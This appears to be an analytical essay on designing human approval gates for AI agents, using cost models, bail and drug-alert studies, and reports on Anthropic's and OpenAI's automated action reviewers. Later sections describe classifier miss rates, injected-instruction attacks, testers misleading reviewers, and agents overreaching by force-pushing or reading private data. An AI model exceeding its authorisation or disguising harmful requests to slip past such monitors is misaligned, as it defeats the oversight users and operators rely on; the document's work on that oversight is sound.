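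A simple cost calculation gives an idea of how far the extra typing should push people towards the quicker answer. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an action is harmful. L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, D is the cost of refusing a harmless one, and e is the cost of typing a reason. If only approvals need a reason, approving has an expected cost of qL + e and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q)D. The reviewer does better to refuse when

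q > (D − e) / (L + D)

If only refusals need a reason, the minus sign becomes a plus, so a person needs to be more suspicious to justify refusing. If both answers need a reason, e cancels out, and having to type one doesn't favour either answer.

If a wrong refusal wastes five minutes and a reason takes 22 seconds to type, the typing moves the cutoff by only about 7%. But D is zero for someone who loses nothing by refusing, so even a little typing makes refusing the better choice for that person. This may be why retyping deterred so many people from approving harmless requests in the permission experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, whose participants lost nothing by giving up on the game.

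Doctors who override drug alerts, by contrast, have already decided to prescribe the drug, and typing "CCCC" as the reason takes a second. A hospital can also require a password for overrides, which slows the doctor down without recording a reason that a colleague could check. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

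### Bail judges who had to explain a departure

A change to bail decisions in Kentucky resembles an approval step that asks for a written reason only when the reviewer rejects the agent's proposal. From June 2011, state law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with a low or moderate computed risk of missing court or being rearrested. Albright (2024) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that judges usually decided by phone within a few minutes. They could reject the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the court officer on the line.

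Albright compared these cases with high-risk cases, which came with no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The risk levels themselves can't explain much of this rise, because Albright estimates that judges had already consulted them in about 81% of cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, because the legislature would take some of the blame if a defendant committed a crime after release.

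Judges mostly became more lenient towards everyone the recommendation covered, and did not get much better at separating low-risk defendants from riskier ones. Albright's estimates imply that the share without money bail rose from 60% to about 75% for the lowest risk score, and from 18% to about 28% for the highest score the recommendation covered. The d′ between these two groups barely changed, from about 1.17 to 1.25.

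The law introduced the recommendation and the duty to explain a departure at the same time, so the figures can't separate their effects. Judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it, which suggests that having to give a brief spoken reason did little to deter them. The protection from blame that the recommendation offered judges was probably more important.

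Someone who approves an agent's command has similar protection from blame, since the agent proposed the command and explained why. Someone who refuses has less protection, and requiring a reason only for refusals would also make refusing more work.

Judges also differed in how often they followed the recommendation. Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Stevenson (2018) also found that responses to the same law varied by place. A company that introduces one rule for all its reviewers should therefore check the rule's effect on each team.

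### The case for asking on both answers

Requiring a reason only for approvals adds work to the answer that lets a harmful action through. Reviewers can still refuse quickly, which helps when they notice that the agent is about to delete the wrong database.

A written reason for a refusal has a different use, because it tells the agent what to change. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automated reviewer that sends back a rationale with each denial. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. The paper does not compare this with denials that gave no rationale, so it is unknown how much the rationale contributed.

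Requiring a reason for both approvals and refusals removes the incentive to choose whichever answer needs no explanation, and it adds little work compared with requiring reasons only for approvals. At a 97% approval rate, 1,000 prompts lead to 970 approvals and 30 refusals. If each reason takes 22 seconds, explaining the approvals takes nearly six hours, and explaining the refusals adds 11 minutes. Tao and colleagues also required a reason for both answers in their student experiment.

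If an action needs a written reason, requiring one for both approvals and refusals seems the best default. The approval gate should accept "I can't tell what this script does" as a complete reason for refusing. Otherwise, a reviewer who doesn't understand a request might find it easier to invent a reason for approving it.

### When a reason pays for itself

The net gain from requiring a written reason, averaged over all prompts of a given kind, is

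pΔhL − (1 − p)ΔfD − Δt·w

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, Δh is the increase in the share of harmful actions that reviewers refuse, and L is the loss avoided by each such refusal. Δf is the increase in the share of harmless actions they refuse, and D is the loss caused by each of those refusals. Δt is the extra time per prompt, and w is the value of the reviewer's time. The formula takes the benefit of stopping more harm and subtracts the losses from extra wrong refusals and the value of the extra time.

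In the student experiment, Δh was 0.24 and Δt was 22 seconds. Suppose Δf is zero, the reviewer's time is worth $100 an hour, and the average harmful action costs $10,000. The extra time then costs about 61 cents per prompt, while stopping an additional 24% of harmful actions saves an average of $2,400 per harmful request. Requiring a reason saves money overall if p is above 0.61/2,400, or about 1 action in 3,900.

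These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured Δh for people approving an agent's actions, and the break-even point changes a lot with the assumptions. In the table, D is $8.33, the value of five minutes at $100 an hour.

| Assumptions | Share of harmful actions needed to break even |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 3,900 |
| Average loss of $1,000 | 1 in 390 |
| Δh of 0.06 | 1 in 980 |
| Reviewers refuse 10% more harmless actions | 1 in 1,660 |
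| Δh of 0.06 and 10% more harmless refusals | 1 in 420 |

L has to be the average loss from the same actions that p counts. If p includes every unwanted action, most of them may be cheap to fix, which lowers L. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful actions cost $50 each and one costs $10,000. The average loss is then about $150, and requiring a reason is worthwhile only if at least about 1 request in 59 is harmful.

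This is why the requirement should depend on the action. If the worst likely result of a command is a $10 clean-up, a quarter of those requests would have to be harmful to justify making people type a reason. A team would do better to let that command run automatically. Dropping a live table is a much stronger candidate for a written reason, because L can be very large even if the agent is usually right.

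Δh probably also shrinks as people write more reasons, because they settle on stock phrases. Requiring reasons for routine actions could then make the reasons for dangerous ones less useful. Suppose a reviewer sees 10 risky requests a day, of which 1 in 200 is harmful, and 90 routine ones, of which 1 in 5,000 is harmful. Under the original assumptions, the team gains about $114 a day by asking for reasons only on the risky requests. If asking on all 100 reduces Δh to 0.06 for every request, the team loses about $20 a day.

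### A model of limited attention

Turan modelled a related problem in June 2026, in which asking a person about more actions lets more of the dangerous ones through. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. The next table shows how the best policy depends on that number. The last two columns give the share of dangerous actions that went ahead.

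| Requests before reliability falls | Best share of actions to send for review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Without fatigue in the model, the best policy was to ask about almost everything, because Turan weighted a missed catastrophic action 50 times as heavily as a needless prompt and the automated guard was poor at sorting the hard cases. Adding fatigue reversed that result, but the fatigue curve was Turan's own assumption.

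The 125 actions in the model are also unlike those in an ordinary queue. Turan labelled them by hand and chose hard cases, such as disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming. By those labels, 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a real gate would let through, although the model's premise that attention is limited is plausible.

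Turan's data also show how hard it is to agree on which actions are risky. Three AI personas stood in for human reviewers and labelled every action. The cautious persona labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Real colleagues may disagree less, but a team should expect arguments over which actions need a reason, and it would help to settle them before anyone has to answer a prompt.

### Automated review before a person is asked

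If a second model handles most requests, people have fewer prompts to answer and more time for each. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project directory and actions that only read files go ahead without further review. A classifier model judges most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't influence the classifier toward a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

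The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking. It reasons through the case only if that answer flags the action, and then makes the final decision. Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone too far and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed | d′ for real overreach | c |
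|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 2.88 | −0.07 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% | 3.61 | 0.85 |

The calculation of d′ and c assumes that all the ordinary actions are harmless. The second stage is better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, but it also raises the threshold for blocking so much that more harmful actions get through. With only 52 examples of real overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

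A human approval step could copy part of this design by asking for a quick answer first and a written reason only when something looks wrong. But the classifier's first answer leans towards blocking, while tired people lean towards approving, so the software should decide when to ask for a reason rather than rely on the reviewer's suspicion.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, so it is useful to ask which part of the user's instructions covers this exact action.

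Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks against it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid instructions in the material that agents read. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only about 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted almost all the attacks without the checks. The automated check made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

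When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if no one is available to answer. The return to manual approval is a good moment to require a written reason, because the agent has repeatedly tried to do things it shouldn't. The prompt could show the blocked actions and ask what the agent was trying to achieve.

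OpenAI's version relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work freely. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

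At 22 seconds each, writing reasons for all 720 requests would take 4.4 hours. Writing them for only the three that reached a user would take about a minute, which leaves plenty of time to investigate each request.

Automated review also raises the share of harmful actions among those people see. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the automated reviewer performs as well as Anthropic's two-stage classifier did. It would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. If a person then reviewed all the blocked actions, about 1 in 6 would be harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000. A written reason would easily be worth the time it takes on these requests, but no person would see the other 17 harmful actions before they ran.

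OpenAI's reviewer also misses some harmful actions. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of hidden-instruction attacks that involved stealing secrets, uploading data or running an attacker's code. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. Written reasons can't help with actions that never trigger an approval prompt, so organisations still need other monitoring.

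### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also reduce the number of prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. One group had to approve every action, another had automated review, and a third wrote four rules before starting. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule always allowed the action, required the agent to ask first, or prohibited it.

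The people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to a permission prompt. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Before the task, they had said that an agent should never take some of these actions. When 56 such actions came up as prompts, they approved 24.

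Choosing "ask" was reasonable for some categories, such as spending, because the agent sometimes had to spend money to finish the task. It made less sense for private information. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked those attempts without stopping any useful work. Participants didn't know this when they wrote their rules, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never".

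The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. They might save more time over several weeks, since people would write them only once.

The experiment does not show that writing rules made people worse at reviewing. Their rules determined which prompts they saw, and the groups differed in other ways. Recruitment for the rule-writing group also continued after random assignment to the three groups had ended. The gap was similar among the people recruited before that point, although only 16 of them wrote rules.

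The rules developers write for Claude Code often have the opposite problem. Many are so broad that auto mode has to ignore them for its classifier to see the commands. Useful rules would fall between these extremes. A developer might always allow one named test command, always block changes to the live customer database, and require a written reason for other database changes. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could suggest a rule for that colleague alone.

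### When stopping an action does harm

All these designs can also stop something that needs to happen. A randomised trial by Brian Strom and colleagues shows how serious this can be. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes an alert that made it almost impossible to prescribe warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both can cause dangerous bleeding.

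The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the hard-stop alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. According to Penn Medicine, 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group led to the response the researchers wanted, compared with 13.5% in the usual-practice group. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a doctor's blog post, gives the counts as 111 of 194 alerts and 20 of 148.

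But the alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed.

The trial's main measure would not have revealed the problem, because it counted a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. The hard stop produced about 85 more of these successes than would have been expected at the usual-practice rate, along with the four delays. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of the avoided drug combinations would have hurt someone, which these figures do not show.

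This kind of harm appears uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Most of those that tracked patients also reported benefits. But one study found that infections after heart surgery rose when an alert encouraged doctors to stop preventive antibiotics sooner.

An approval gate can cause similar trouble when an agent is trying to fix something urgent, such as a failed payment system. Suppose wrongly refusing such an action costs $10,000, as much as approving a harmful one. If requiring a reason makes reviewers refuse 1% more of the harmless actions, roughly 1 in 25 requests or more must be harmful for the requirement to be worth its cost, instead of 1 in 3,900.

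Some hard stops in medicine let a doctor continue after consulting a pharmacist or specialist, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains. An approval gate could offer a similar route for urgent work. The reviewer could call a second person who knows the system, get a decision within minutes and write the full reason afterwards. The organisation would need to keep someone on call, because an unanswered request blocks the action just as a refusal would.
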